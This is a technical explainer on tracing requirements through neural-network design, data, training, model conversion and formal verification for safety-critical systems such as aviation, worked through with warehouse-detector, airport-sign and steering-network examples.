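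A program that behaves randomly can also be fully traceable. Suppose a radio is required to wait a random time between 10 and 50 milliseconds before it resends a message. One line of code does this, and its link to the requirement is obvious. Traceability depends on whether a person can connect each part of a program to a reason for it.

### Nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels

A proof needs a condition R(x, y) that determines, for every input x, whether output y is acceptable. For the alarm stage, x is a flag and the condition fits on one line, but for a detector, x is a picture. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe an experimental network they built to find airport signs in pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each input is 49,152 numbers.

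Engineers can easily write the requirement "the output is 1 if a person is in the zone", which is about the warehouse, but they can't turn it into a condition on the 49,152 input numbers. If they define a person as an upright shape between 1.5 and 2 metres tall, they exclude anyone who crouches, uses a wheelchair or stands behind a crate, and include a coat stand. Further rules would remove some of these errors and introduce others.

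The requirement is still testable, because people can label pictures. But their labels give the right answer only for the pictures they have labeled. Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that the specifications of perception systems have no clear bounds and are not well suited to being written as constraints that a tool could prove. They add that the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it learns.

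This problem comes from the task, and some networks don't have it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces a slower conventional algorithm. Engineers can compare the network with that algorithm on any input. They still can't interpret the individual weights, but they can use the algorithm as a specification to check the network against.

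### No design between the requirement and the weights

In conventional software, low-level requirements divide the work into pieces small enough to code. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why this level is generally missing for a network. If engineers could divide the task into subtasks and describe each one, they could also program the subtasks by hand. They use a network because programming by hand has failed or given worse results, as it did in computer vision after decades of work. A safety conference rejected the paper, and one reviewer called its proposed replacements for trace links immature. The argument about the missing level doesn't depend on those proposals, and it explains why better documentation would not supply that level.

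Engineers can still divide the system around the network. In the airport study, the network only finds the sign and puts a frame around it, and conventional text-recognition software then reads the letters. The reading step can have its own requirement and tests. Engineers can't divide the network itself in this way. Its architecture specifies the layers and their sizes, but no engineer decided that one layer should find edges and another should find letters. Training determined what each layer does, and interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards.

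Extending the warehouse matrix to the detector would require a row for every weight. Most weights contribute to the result for almost every picture, so nearly every cell would be marked, and the matrix would contain no information. Aravantinos and Diehl also consider linking each weight to the training pictures that influenced it most. Software could produce these links, but a reviewer would learn nothing from them because nobody can explain what a single neuron is for.

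### Retraining changes the whole network

Change impact analysis assumes that most of a program stays the same after an edit. Training works differently. For each weight w, the algorithm calculates how much a small change in w would alter the loss L, a number that measures the error, and then moves w a small step in the direction that reduces it:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Every weight that influenced the error therefore changes.

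The neuron from the first example shows the effect. It has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.3. Suppose that an output above 0.4 means "obstacle". The neuron misses a crouching person because its output for that picture is only 0.2, so the team trains it once on the picture, with a target output of 1 and η = 0.5. If L is half the squared error, each weight changes by 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) × its input, and the bias by 0.5 × 0.8. The weights become 2.12 and −0.96, and the bias becomes 0.1.

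| Picture | Inputs | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing person | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.50, obstacle | 0.97, obstacle |
| Crouching person | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.20, missed | 0.64, obstacle |
| Shadow in an empty zone | 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.05, empty | 0.49, false alarm |

The correction has changed all three parameters and caused a new error on a picture that nobody was working on. In practice the team would train on many pictures at once, including shadows if it had any, and this would counteract the harmful change to the weights. Such errors remain a risk for kinds of picture that are missing from the data.

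Dmitriev and colleagues made such corrections in the airport study because their network at first did worse on the test pictures than on those used to tune it. The most common causes were too few training pictures for a particular condition and badly placed frames around the signs. The team corrected the data and retrained the network. In hand-written software, a fix for one lighting condition might affect a single function, and the trace links would show which tests to repeat. Retraining produces a different network, and all the earlier tests were run on the old one. Engineers sometimes freeze most layers and retrain only the last few, which changes fewer weights, but every picture still passes through the changed layers.

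### Why structural coverage reveals so little

Testers measure structural coverage to find code that their requirements-based tests never run. Such code may point to a missing test or to a function that nobody asked for. Inference code for a simple network looks roughly like this:

```
for each neuron:
    total = bias
    for each input: total = total + weight * input
    if total > 0: output = total
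    else: output = 0
```

Processing a single picture runs every line of the code. In a network with thousands of neurons, some totals will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so it also covers both branches of the `if`. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a result from *DeepXplore*, a study of network testing, in which one randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage. The strictest coverage measure in DO-178C, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Here the decision has only one condition, so the measure requires nothing beyond covering both branches.

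If no test of the warehouse software includes a dark picture, the line in `skip_dark_pictures` that drops such pictures never runs. The coverage report lists the line as not run, and an engineer asks what it is for. A trained detector may also have learned to ignore dark pictures, but this behaviour is spread over the weights. No line of code corresponds to it, so the report still shows 100% coverage.

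Researchers have proposed other measures, such as the share of neurons that the tests activate, but a test set can activate every neuron without including any pictures of children. Dmitriev and colleagues consider such measures among possible remedies for higher assurance levels, but say they need further analysis before anyone assigns them to a level.

### The DO-178C objectives one by one

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, upgraded the airport sign detector from level D to level C and listed 23 further objectives for the upgrade. Level D does not require the low-level objectives. They left planning and source code off the list because they expected no special difficulty there. The new system has two differently built networks and a safety monitor that blocks the output if the networks disagree. The table groups the objectives by how the team dealt with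 them, and the last column assesses the result.

| Objective | What the team did | What the check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements are verifiable, follow standards and contain accurate algorithms | Peer review of the text | The same as for other software |
| Low-level requirements exist | Counted the trained networks as low-level requirements | Only that the networks exist |
| Low-level requirements comply with high-level ones, are accurate and consistent, and contain accurate algorithms | Tested the networks on labelled pictures | How often the networks are right on pictures like these |
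| Architecture is consistent and compatible with high-level requirements | The same tests | The same |
| Low-level requirements and architecture follow standards | Peer review of the network models | Suitable layers and settings, but nothing about the weights |
| Test cases, procedures and results are correct | Checked how the test pictures cover the requirements; reviewed procedures and results | The same as for other software |
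| The executable code complies with low-level requirements and is robust | Tested the network models instead; code and model can be compared on the same inputs | Once someone makes the comparison, that the product computes what the model does |
| Derived low-level requirements go to the safety assessment | Judged this infeasible; relied on the two networks and the monitor | Nothing about what the networks have added |
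| Low-level requirements trace to high-level ones | The same | Nothing about why any weight is there |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | Found no suitable measure; relied on the two networks and the monitor | Nothing about untested behaviour |
| Tests cover every statement | Left out as unrepresentative; relied on the two networks and the monitor | Nothing about untested behaviour |
| Tests cover the links between software components | Left this to conventional analysis | The same as for other software, once someone does it |

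The paper counts 14 of the 23 objectives as directly met, 4 objectives for executable code as covered by tests of the networks, and 5 as justified by the architecture, but its table cites the architecture for only 4. The fifth seems to be the objective in the last row, which conventional methods could satisfy but the study didn't include.

The 14 objectives are less reassuring than they sound. One is met by definition, and five more depend on tests, although in ordinary software reviewers could establish them by reading the design. The objective that low-level requirements be consistent is also no longer meaningful. Two written requirements can specify opposite outputs, as LLR-5 and LLR-9 did, but a frozen network always produces the same output for a given input, so it can't have this kind of conflict even when that output is wrong.

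Compliance also means something different for a neural network. A function that satisfied its low-level requirement in 95% of tests would normally go back to the programmer. Aravantinos and Diehl note that nobody can expect a network to pass every test, so the airport detector's requirement asks for an average "precision" above 95%. Peer review of the wording remains important, because this requirement defines precision as the share of real signs that the network finds, which engineers usually call recall. A network that finds every real sign but also reports signs on blank walls would satisfy it.

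The four objectives the architecture is supposed to cover are the ones that would expose unintended behaviour. The monitor may limit the harm when one network goes wrong, but safety engineers can't use it to find out what either network has learned. According to Dmitriev and colleagues, the European guidance of the time had no counterpart to any of these objectives.

### What weights and datasets count as

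To apply a standard like DO-178C, engineers have to decide where the network belongs among the design levels. There are several competing answers.

| Proposal | Training data | Weights | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitriev and colleagues | Part of the high-level requirements | Low-level requirements | The data against the written requirements, and the code against the network |
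| Aravantinos and Diehl | With the network architecture and training settings, a substitute for low-level requirements | Part of the source code | Whether the same data and settings produce the same weights |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean | With the code, the source of the function | An implementation with a statistical link to its requirements | The measured error rate and its uncertainty |
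| SAE and EUROCAE | The definition of the model | A design that a machine has produced | The training process and its tools |

Dmitriev and colleagues treat a network's structure and weights as low-level requirements, which fits the definition, because a programmer who has them needs little further information to write the code. Engineers can then run the code and the original network on the same pictures and compare the outputs number by number, which is a strict and useful check. But a low-level requirement also normally lets a reviewer see how the design meets the level above, and weights don't. In the team's first proposal, for level D, engineers train the network at system level, and one set of written requirements serves as both system and high-level requirements. The objective that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements is then "implicitly satisfied" without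 any comparison. Certification authorities objected to such merged levels in 2003.

Reviewers can check more when the dataset is treated as a requirement, because they can compare it with the written requirements. In the airport study, the system requirements say that the detector must recognise signs less than 75 metres away, but the data requirements for the level C version specify pictures taken from 10 to 16 metres. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that the numbers in the system requirements were arbitrary, so the mismatch may not matter for a demonstration. In a real project, it would leave most of the required range without data, and a reviewer could discover this before anyone trained the network.

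A dataset can't replace the written requirement. A program that stored 500 labelled pictures and looked up the answers would meet a requirement consisting only of those pictures, but it would fail on a new one. The written requirement covers every sign in the stated conditions, not just the examples in the dataset, so Dmitriev and colleagues keep both.

Aravantinos and Diehl put the same dataset one level lower, since the training software needs the data, network architecture and training settings to generate the weights. An assessor then knows which items the developer must keep and can repeat the training. But a reader still can't deduce what the network will do from 10,000 pictures and a settings file, so the proposal provides the training software's input rather than a design that people can review.

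In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, from a project by the aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write that a machine learning system's function depends on data as well as code. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the same project's comparison of training with compilation, which turns source code into an executable program. In training, unlike compilation, the whole process influences the output, from the data to the specialised hardware. A compiler must preserve the meaning of code that people can read, but training has no such code to start from.

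Zietsman quotes the report as calling the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The phrase describes the link, not whether the network gives the same answer twice to the same input. The advantage of a statistical link is that an assessor can ask for a number. If the detector misses nobody in 3,000 independent pictures of people, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, provided that the pictures represent the people it will have to detect in use. But this figure comes from testing and doesn't show whether the misses will all fall on one group, such as people in dark clothes.

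SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the statement of concerns produced with EUROCAE, examines whether existing aerospace standards suit machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise one of its concerns, that defining models by data makes it difficult to capture requirements, trace them and represent the design explicitly. On this view, the network is a design, but a training algorithm made it. An assessor might respond by checking the algorithm, as aviation does for tools that generate code. That check can show that the algorithm reduced the loss correctly, but not that the loss and the data expressed what the engineers wanted.

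Dmitriev and colleagues considered a fifth possibility, treating the weights as configuration data, like a table of settings. They rejected it because DO-178C would then require engineers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. An assessor could easily confirm that the file was complete and undamaged, but this wouldn't show whether the weights were right.

These proposals differ little on what people can know about a network. An assessor who encounters any of them should ask how the developer compared the weights with the requirements. If the developer used a test, the assessor should judge it as a test, even if the compliance table lists it under design review.

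### Whether tracing to the component's boundary is enough

*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) raises the question of how detailed trace links must be. If a car is required to stop for pedestrians, must that requirement be linked to specific parts of the network, or is it enough to link it to a million training pictures of people crossing?

Engineers could reasonably argue for tracing requirements to the network as a whole and no further. When they buy a temperature sensor, they don't trace their requirements to its transistors. They specify what it must deliver, test it and link the requirement to the whole sensor. They could treat the detector the same way, linking HLR-1 to the complete network and testing its inputs and outputs. Every requirement would then have an implementation, and every component would serve a requirement.

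Backward tracing, which exposed `skip_dark_pictures`, can miss unintended behavior inside a trained network. Suppose everyone in the warehouse's training pictures wears a yellow safety vest. The network may learn to detect vests instead of people. If the test pictures come from the same warehouse, it passes, and the link from HLR-1 to the network looks correct. Then a visitor without a vest walks into the zone and the siren stays silent. In hand-written software, a function called `find_vest` would have appeared in the matrix without a requirement, and somebody would have asked about it, but in the network the vest detector is part of a component already linked to HLR-1.

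A test with people in ordinary clothes would also have exposed the error, but somebody would have had to think of it. Backward tracing doesn't depend on that, because it looks for any function that no requirement explains. A sensor is also easier to treat as a closed box, because it has a few inputs with known ranges and its manufacturer can explain how it works. Tracing only to a network's boundary can be enough if its inputs are few enough to test thoroughly or its failures do little harm. It isn't enough for a detector that people's lives depend on, because it omits the backward tracing that finds functions nobody asked for.

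## Tracing requirements through data and training

Engineers can't link a requirement to particular weights, but they can record how the weights were produced. They trace the requirement to the conditions in which the network must work, then to the images that show those conditions, and then through training to the file that runs in the product. This chain takes the place of low-level requirements, which a network doesn't have.

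### Six links from the requirement to the product

For the warehouse detector, part of the chain might look like this. SYS-1 requires an alert when an obstacle enters the zone. Under the ODD, the detector must work in light between 50 and 1,000 lux. One data requirement is 2,000 pictures taken between 50 and 200 lux, and version 7 of the dataset contains 2,140 of them. Training run 31 used version 7 to produce a trained model. Engineers then converted that model into the inference model, the frozen form that runs on the camera's processor.

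| Link | What the team records | Who checks what | Example of a bad link |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement to ODD | Each condition, its range and the requirement behind it | Safety engineers and people who know the site look for missing conditions | Nothing about people who crouch |
| ODD to data requirements | The number and source of pictures for each condition | A reviewer who wrote neither compares the two lists | The ODD starts at 50 lux, the data requirements at 100 |
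| Data requirements to dataset | The origin of each picture, its tags and every later change | A reviewer counts the tags and compares a sample with the pictures | Someone darkened daylight pictures and tagged them "50 lux" |
| Dataset to training run | Versions of data, code and software, the settings and the random seed | A second engineer repeats the run from the record | The record names a folder whose contents have changed since |
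| Training run to trained model | Training curves, test results and an identifier for the weights | A tester from outside the training team runs the test pictures | The team picked the best of 40 runs by their test results |
| Trained model to inference model | Every conversion step, the tools and the permitted difference | The software team runs both models on the same pictures | The team compared only the average accuracy |

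The label inspection described earlier belongs to the third link. An auditor can trace one condition, such as dim light, through all six links. The trace should end with a test result for the inference model in dim light, because an average over all pictures could hide a failure in that condition.

### The W-shaped process and learning assurance

EASA's March 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not yet a binding rule, arranges this work in a W-shaped process. It has two descents and two climbs, one more of each than the V-shaped process used for ordinary software.

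1. On the first descent, engineers write the requirements for the neural network component, prepare the data and train the network.
2. They climb to the middle peak by testing the trained model on pictures kept out of the training.
3. On the second descent, they convert the model and build it into the product.
4. On the last climb, they verify the inference model, check the data and training again independently, and verify the component against its requirements.

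Dmitriev and colleagues point out that the middle peak lets engineers test the model before the product's hardware or software exists. If the test fails, the team goes back to the data or the training settings. The parts of the product that don't learn go through an ordinary V at the same time.

The concept paper calls these activities learning assurance, meaning planned actions to show that the team found and corrected errors in the training process. Several of the paper's numbered objectives concern tracing.

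| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the ODD and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole system |
| DA-04 | Write requirements for the data, including its traceability from origin to final use |
| DA-08, DA-09 | Pass derived requirements to the safety assessment, and validate them |
| DM-07 | Verify the data at every step, link each dataset to its sources and show that each operation is repeatable |
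| LM-07 | Show that the training is reproducible |
| LM-10 | Test the trained model against its requirements, and confirm that the test cases cover all of them |
| IMP-01 | Set requirements for implementation, including the permitted difference between the trained and the inference model |
| IMP-04 | Identify every change to the model after training and check its effect on behaviour |

DA-08 and DA-09 fill part of the gap on derived requirements that Dmitriev and colleagues found in the earlier guidance. They cover requirements that people write during the process, such as a new ODD parameter or a choice of training algorithm, but not functions that the network learns by itself. If the warehouse detector learns to look for yellow vests, the team has no written requirement to pass to the safety engineers.

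The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) follows nearly the same order in six stages. The team sets the scope of the component within its system, derives safety requirements for performance and robustness, manages the data, trains the model, verifies it and deploys it. The people who train the model do not see the verification data, and they log their decisions with reasons. AMLAS covers the move to the product's hardware in its last stage, whereas EASA sets separate objectives for conversion. The main difference is that a developer using AMLAS hands over an assurance case for the component, made by completing the argument template that AMLAS supplies for each stage. The objectives in the W-shaped process specify what to show, but the developer still has to assemble the argument.

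### Deriving the ODD

Aviation guidance distinguishes between the operational domain, which covers the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) of the neural network component. A developer has to derive the ODD from the operational domain, but the guidance contains little about how to do so. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure and tries it on PYCASX, a research system that warns pilots of possible collisions and advises them how to avoid them. PYCASX uses two neural networks, one for vertical advice and one for horizontal, to replace lookup tables that take up too much memory.

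The engineers begin with a table that lists each of the system's operating conditions, its range, and whether the system must work under that condition. They drop the conditions that do not matter to the network's function and convert the rest into quantities the network receives. They then add properties of the sensors and anything else that could affect the data, and experts review the result.

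Altitude is an example of this conversion. PYCASX must operate between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the vertical network needs only the difference in altitude between two aircraft. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute, so they can approach each other vertically at up to 10,000 feet a minute. The network's look-ahead time is at most 60 seconds, so the ODD covers differences of up to 10,000 feet in either direction, and the training data must include that whole range.

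The ODD for the horizontal network lists 18 attributes, while an earlier ODD for the same task, from the European research project MLEAP, lists six. The shorter list leaves out the type of aircraft, for example, so a dataset that satisfies it could contain helicopters. Werner and colleagues judged that they had fully met 8 of the 11 requirements they had taken from the guidance.

The table has a column for how often each value should occur, but it is blank for 9 of the vertical network's 16 attributes. Werner and colleagues explain that these distributions depend on the data, so a developer can fill them in only after collecting it. The column then describes the dataset and can't reveal that the dataset is unbalanced. A developer should at least write down the expected distribution before collecting the data.

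The ODD also sets the pilot's reaction time to 0 seconds, as earlier research did. The system's list of operating conditions has no such entry, so this is a derived requirement. Under DA-08, the safety engineers must see it. If a pilot takes 5 seconds to react, two aircraft approaching each other at the maximum rate lose another 833 feet of vertical separation.

### Linking pictures to requirements

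The airport sign detector from the previous section has a longer chain of written requirements than most research systems, so a reviewer can check one level against another. One mismatch, already described, is between the required range of 75 metres and pictures taken from 10 to 16 metres. The chain also contains a requirement for the network itself, which concerns signs between 10 and 30 pixels high.

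A sign's height in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so a range of 10 to 30 pixels corresponds to a threefold range of distances. If a sign is 10 pixels high at 75 metres, it is 30 pixels high at 25 metres and between 47 and 75 pixels high in the pictures that the data requirements specify. Another lens could bring the signs in those pictures within the range, but a sign at 75 metres would then be less than 10 pixels high, so no single camera satisfies all three requirements.

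The weather conditions don't match either, because the system must work "with clear visibility" but the data requirements include rain, snow and fog. EASA allows an ODD to be wider than the system's operating conditions in exceptional cases, because additional data can improve a model. If that is why the team included bad weather, it should record the reason, or a later reader may assume the detector is approved for fog.

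The data requirements name 20 values of six attributes, and Dmitriev and colleagues gave each value its own identifier.

- Airport: San Francisco, Boston, San Diego
- Weather: fair, rain, snow, fog
- Time of day: dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk
- Distance to the sign: 10 to 12, 12 to 14, or 14 to 16 metres
- Camera height: 1.0 to 1.3, 1.3 to 1.6, or 1.6 to 1.9 metres
- Lateral offset of the camera: 0 to 0.7, 0.7 to 1.4, or 1.4 to 2 metres

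The team tagged the pictures during data preparation. Their tool DataTrace fetches the requirements from the requirements database, links each one to the pictures that carry its tag, and produces a traceability matrix and a chart of pictures per requirement. The published matrix covers 552 pictures.

| Attribute | Number of linked pictures |
|---|---|
| Airport | Boston 218, San Diego 48 |
| Weather | Fair 228, rain 108, fog 96, snow 48 |
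| Time of day | Dawn 180, morning 156, dusk 144, afternoon 72 |
| Distance | 552, not divided into ranges |
| Camera height | 552, not divided into ranges |

The authors used the matrix to compare a sample of pictures with the requirements, and the chart to see how evenly the pictures were spread. They concluded that this satisfied the objective of checking the test cases, but don't report how many errors they found. The weather tags add up to 480, so 72 of the 552 pictures seem to have none. All 552 have a distance tag, but the tag doesn't give the range, so the matrix would look the same if every picture came from 10 to 12 metres. San Francisco and the lateral offset have no row, though the published matrix may be an excerpt.

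### Four pictures that satisfy every data requirement

Even with complete tags, a matrix of this kind checks each value separately. The following four pictures would give all 20 requirements a link.

| Picture | Airport | Weather | Time of day | Distance (m) | Height (m) | Offset (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | San Francisco | Fair | Morning | 10–12 | 1.0–1.3 | 0–0.7 |
| 2 | Boston | Rain | Dusk | 12–14 | 1.3–1.6 | 0.7–1.4 |
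| 3 | San Diego | Snow | Afternoon | 14–16 | 1.6–1.9 | 1.4–2 |
| 4 | San Francisco | Fog | Dawn | 10–12 | 1.0–1.3 | 0–0.7 |

There are 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 possible combinations, and these pictures show four of them. None shows snow at dawn or fog in Boston. To check whether a dataset is complete, EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes by operating parameter and counting the data points in each. With 552 pictures, at least 744 of the 1,296 boxes are empty.

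A compromise from software testing is pairwise coverage, which requires every value of one attribute to appear together with every value of each other attribute. The number of such pairs is

(20² − (3² + 4² + 4² + 3² + 3² + 3²)) / 2 = (400 − 68) / 2 = 166.

Each picture contains 15 pairs of values, one for every two of its six attributes. Each of the 4 kinds of weather must appear at each of the 4 times of day, so the team needs at least 16 pictures, and 16 well-chosen ones are enough. But the attributes also form 732 combinations of three values, and 16 pictures contain at most 320 of those, so a detector that fails only when snow, dawn and a distance of more than 14 metres occur together could pass.

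One picture per pair is also weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 95% of signs in a given combination, testers need 59 independent pictures without a miss. That is 944 pictures for 16 combinations and 76,464 for all 1,296. Dmitriev and colleagues produced about 30 labelled pictures a minute with a flight simulator on an ordinary laptop, so the smaller set would take about half an hour and the larger about 42 hours. At that speed, a team that tests on simulated pictures has little reason to test only pairs.

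The study had only about 50 real pictures, taken from published videos. One of the 166 pairs is snow in San Diego, where it almost never snows, so the team would have to simulate that pair or record a reason for omitting it. Pairwise coverage is most useful for deciding which real pictures to collect first.

Counting pictures also depends on naming the right attributes. The list of six doesn't include dirt on the lens or a sign half hidden by a vehicle. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested methods for judging whether datasets are complete and representative, using data from collision avoidance, aircraft damage inspection and air traffic control speech. None of the methods measured either property directly, and all needed careful expert analysis. They gave no helpful results for the speech data.

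### Recording a training run and repeating it

Programmers usually keep versions of their code in Git, which works poorly with thousands of pictures. Dmitriev and colleagues added the tool DVC, which stores the pictures on a separate server while Git keeps a small text file that refers to them. Such tools identify a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents, and changing a single pixel gives a different hash. If a training record contains the hash of the dataset, an auditor can confirm years later that the pictures have not changed. The auditor can check the weights in the same way to confirm that the tested model is the one in the product.

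A team can repeat a training run exactly to check its records, or with changes to check whether the results are stable. If an engineer repeats the run with the same data, code, settings, software, hardware and random seed, and gets the same weights, the record is complete. This doesn't show that the model is good, because the engineer has repeated any mistakes as well. To check stability, the team changes the seed or replaces some of the pictures and compares the results. Suppose five runs with different seeds miss 2, 3, 2, 3 and 11 of 1,000 people. The team could ship one of the better models, but it should first find out what went wrong in the fifth run, because the next retraining might go the same way. The concept paper's objectives also call for evidence on this kind of stability.

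The record should also state how often the team looked at the test results. In the first version of the airport study, Dmitriev and colleagues enlarged the dataset in steps from 100 to 500 pictures until the network reached the required result on the test pictures, so the test results influenced the choice of data. EASA warns that another such round may invalidate the test set and require a new one. Dmitriev and colleagues also split the pictures at random, although the simulator images showed the same signs from several positions, so some signs probably appeared in both the training and test pictures. Reserving one airport for testing would have avoided this.

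### Converting the model for the product

A trained model often needs too much memory or computing time for the product's processor. Engineers therefore remove weights that have little effect (pruning) or store the weights with fewer digits (quantisation). Both change the network's outputs slightly, so engineers run the trained and converted models on the same pictures and compare the results.

The single neuron from the retraining example shows what to look for. After its correction it had weights 2.12 and −0.96 and a bias of 0.1, and an output above 0.4 meant "obstacle". Suppose the processor can store only multiples of 0.25. The weights become 2 and −1, and the bias becomes 0. (Real products usually round much less coarsely.)

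| Picture | Inputs | Trained model | Inference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing person | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.97, obstacle | 0.80, obstacle |
| Crouching person | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.64, obstacle | 0.50, obstacle |
| Person half hidden by a crate | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.43, obstacle | 0.30, missed |
| Shadow in an empty zone | 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.49, false alarm | 0.35, empty |

Both models are right about three pictures out of four, so their accuracy is the same. But the trained model gives a false alarm, while the inference model misses a person. Checking that outputs differ by no more than 0.2 wouldn't reveal this either, since no output changes by more than 0.17. The team should also count the changed decisions, separately for each kind of error, and include many pictures with outputs close to the limit.

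The comparison should start from the original camera image. If the training software shrinks images by averaging neighbouring pixels and the product shrinks them by dropping pixels, the two models receive different inputs, and a comparison that begins after this step misses the difference.

### Generating tests from the requirements

The warehouse detector can still be detecting yellow vests even when every link in the traceability chain is sound. The records show where the model came from and which pictures the team used, but not what the network learned from them. The only evidence of that is how the network behaves on new pictures, and the difficulty is getting pictures that match a particular requirement.

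*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make test images. Each requirement has the form "If a precondition holds, then the network shall do something", and the precondition is built from a fixed list of terms. One requirement for a driving network is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. The requirement is deliberately weaker than the traffic law it comes from, which also forbids following at somewhat greater distances, so any violation of the requirement also breaks the law.

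1. Software labels each training picture with the terms that apply to it.
2. For each requirement, the method selects the training pictures that meet the precondition.
3. Engineers adapt a general image generator to these pictures.
4. The generator produces new pictures that should meet the precondition.
5. The network under test processes them, and a program checks each output against the requirement.

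The main experiments covered 19 requirements for networks that recognise digits, detect eyeglasses or drive a simulated car. Automatic classifiers classified 91.9% of the generated pictures as meeting their precondition. For 17 of the 19 requirements, at least some pictures made the network violate the requirement.

Some failures pointed to faults in the requirements. The driving network often failed to slow down for a red or yellow light, but in the failing pictures the light was far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest limiting the requirement to lights within a distance such as 25 metres. In another study, of networks that classify photographs, a picture of a moth on a daisy was labelled "daisy", and the developer has to decide whether that is a fault.

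The study reports false positive rates below 11.5%, measured as the share of all generated tests that fail even though the picture doesn't meet the precondition. A developer examining failures needs to know what share of the failures is false. One requirement was that the car accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. People examined 30 failures of this requirement, and all 30 were false because the pictures showed a vehicle within that distance. After the researchers changed the selection of training pictures, only 1 test in 1,000 failed, and that failure was also false. Developers therefore need to check a sample of the failures before retraining a network because of them.

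The generator also learns from the same pictures as the network. Mozumder and colleagues found that the generated pictures were about as varied as the training pictures that met the precondition, which they consider a strength. This would be a problem in the warehouse, because a generator adapted to people in yellow vests will tend to produce more of them. However, if an engineer writes a requirement for people in ordinary clothes, the second step finds no training pictures that meet it, which reveals the gap in the data before the generator produces anything.

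## Proving properties of a trained network

A test picture checks the warehouse detector on only one input. Engineers can use proof tools to show that a network behaves as required on every input in a region, even if the region contains infinitely many. The tools calculate with the weights directly, so engineers don't need to know what any individual weight does. But they must first state the property as a condition on the network's numerical inputs and outputs, which for many networks is harder than proving it.

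### Turning a requirement into a condition

Suppose the warehouse's carts steer themselves along the aisles. A loaded cart can tip over in a sharp turn, so one system requirement is that the wheels never turn by more than 20 degrees. Two sensors measure the free space to the left and right, and the software scales each reading to a number between 0 and 1. A network with two neurons then calculates how strongly to steer, and ordinary code turns the wheels by 20 × y degrees towards the side with more room. If x₁ and x₂ are the readings and y is the output, the trained network is

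- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂.

(Real training would produce less tidy weights.)

The engineers work down from the requirement. The wheels turn by 20 × y degrees, so they stay within 20 degrees if y is at most 1. The scaling code keeps both inputs between 0 and 1, which the engineers can prove with the methods for ordinary software. The property is therefore

if 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, then y ≤ 1.

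Many tools expect the opposite statement, a description of a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard format for writing it. In this example, a counterexample is a pair of inputs in the permitted range with y > 1. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds, while "sat" means that the tool has found one. An auditor reading the tool's log can easily confuse the two.

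### Bounding the output by hand

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. The tool starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of each neuron, layer by layer. To find a neuron's largest possible sum, it takes the upper end of the range for inputs with positive weights and the lower end for inputs with negative weights. For the smallest sum, it does the reverse.

In the steering network, x₁ − x₂ ranges from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does h₂. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The neuron h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and h₂ reaches 1 only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Because the method keeps a separate range for each neuron, it misses the fact that they can't both be 1 at once. The tool must return "unknown", since it has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

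Case splitting restores the lost connection. Each neuron is either active, passing on a positive sum, or inactive, outputting 0. The sign of x₁ − x₂ determines whether each of the two neurons is active.

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 − 0 = 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁, so y = x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1 − 0 = 1.

Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so the property holds.

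A tool can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. If it halves both ranges, interval propagation succeeds in each of the four boxes.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ at most | h₂ at most | y at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The strongest current tools use a better kind of bound, which for this network needs no splitting at all. They bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a fixed number. If a neuron's sum z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), then

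max(0, z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l).

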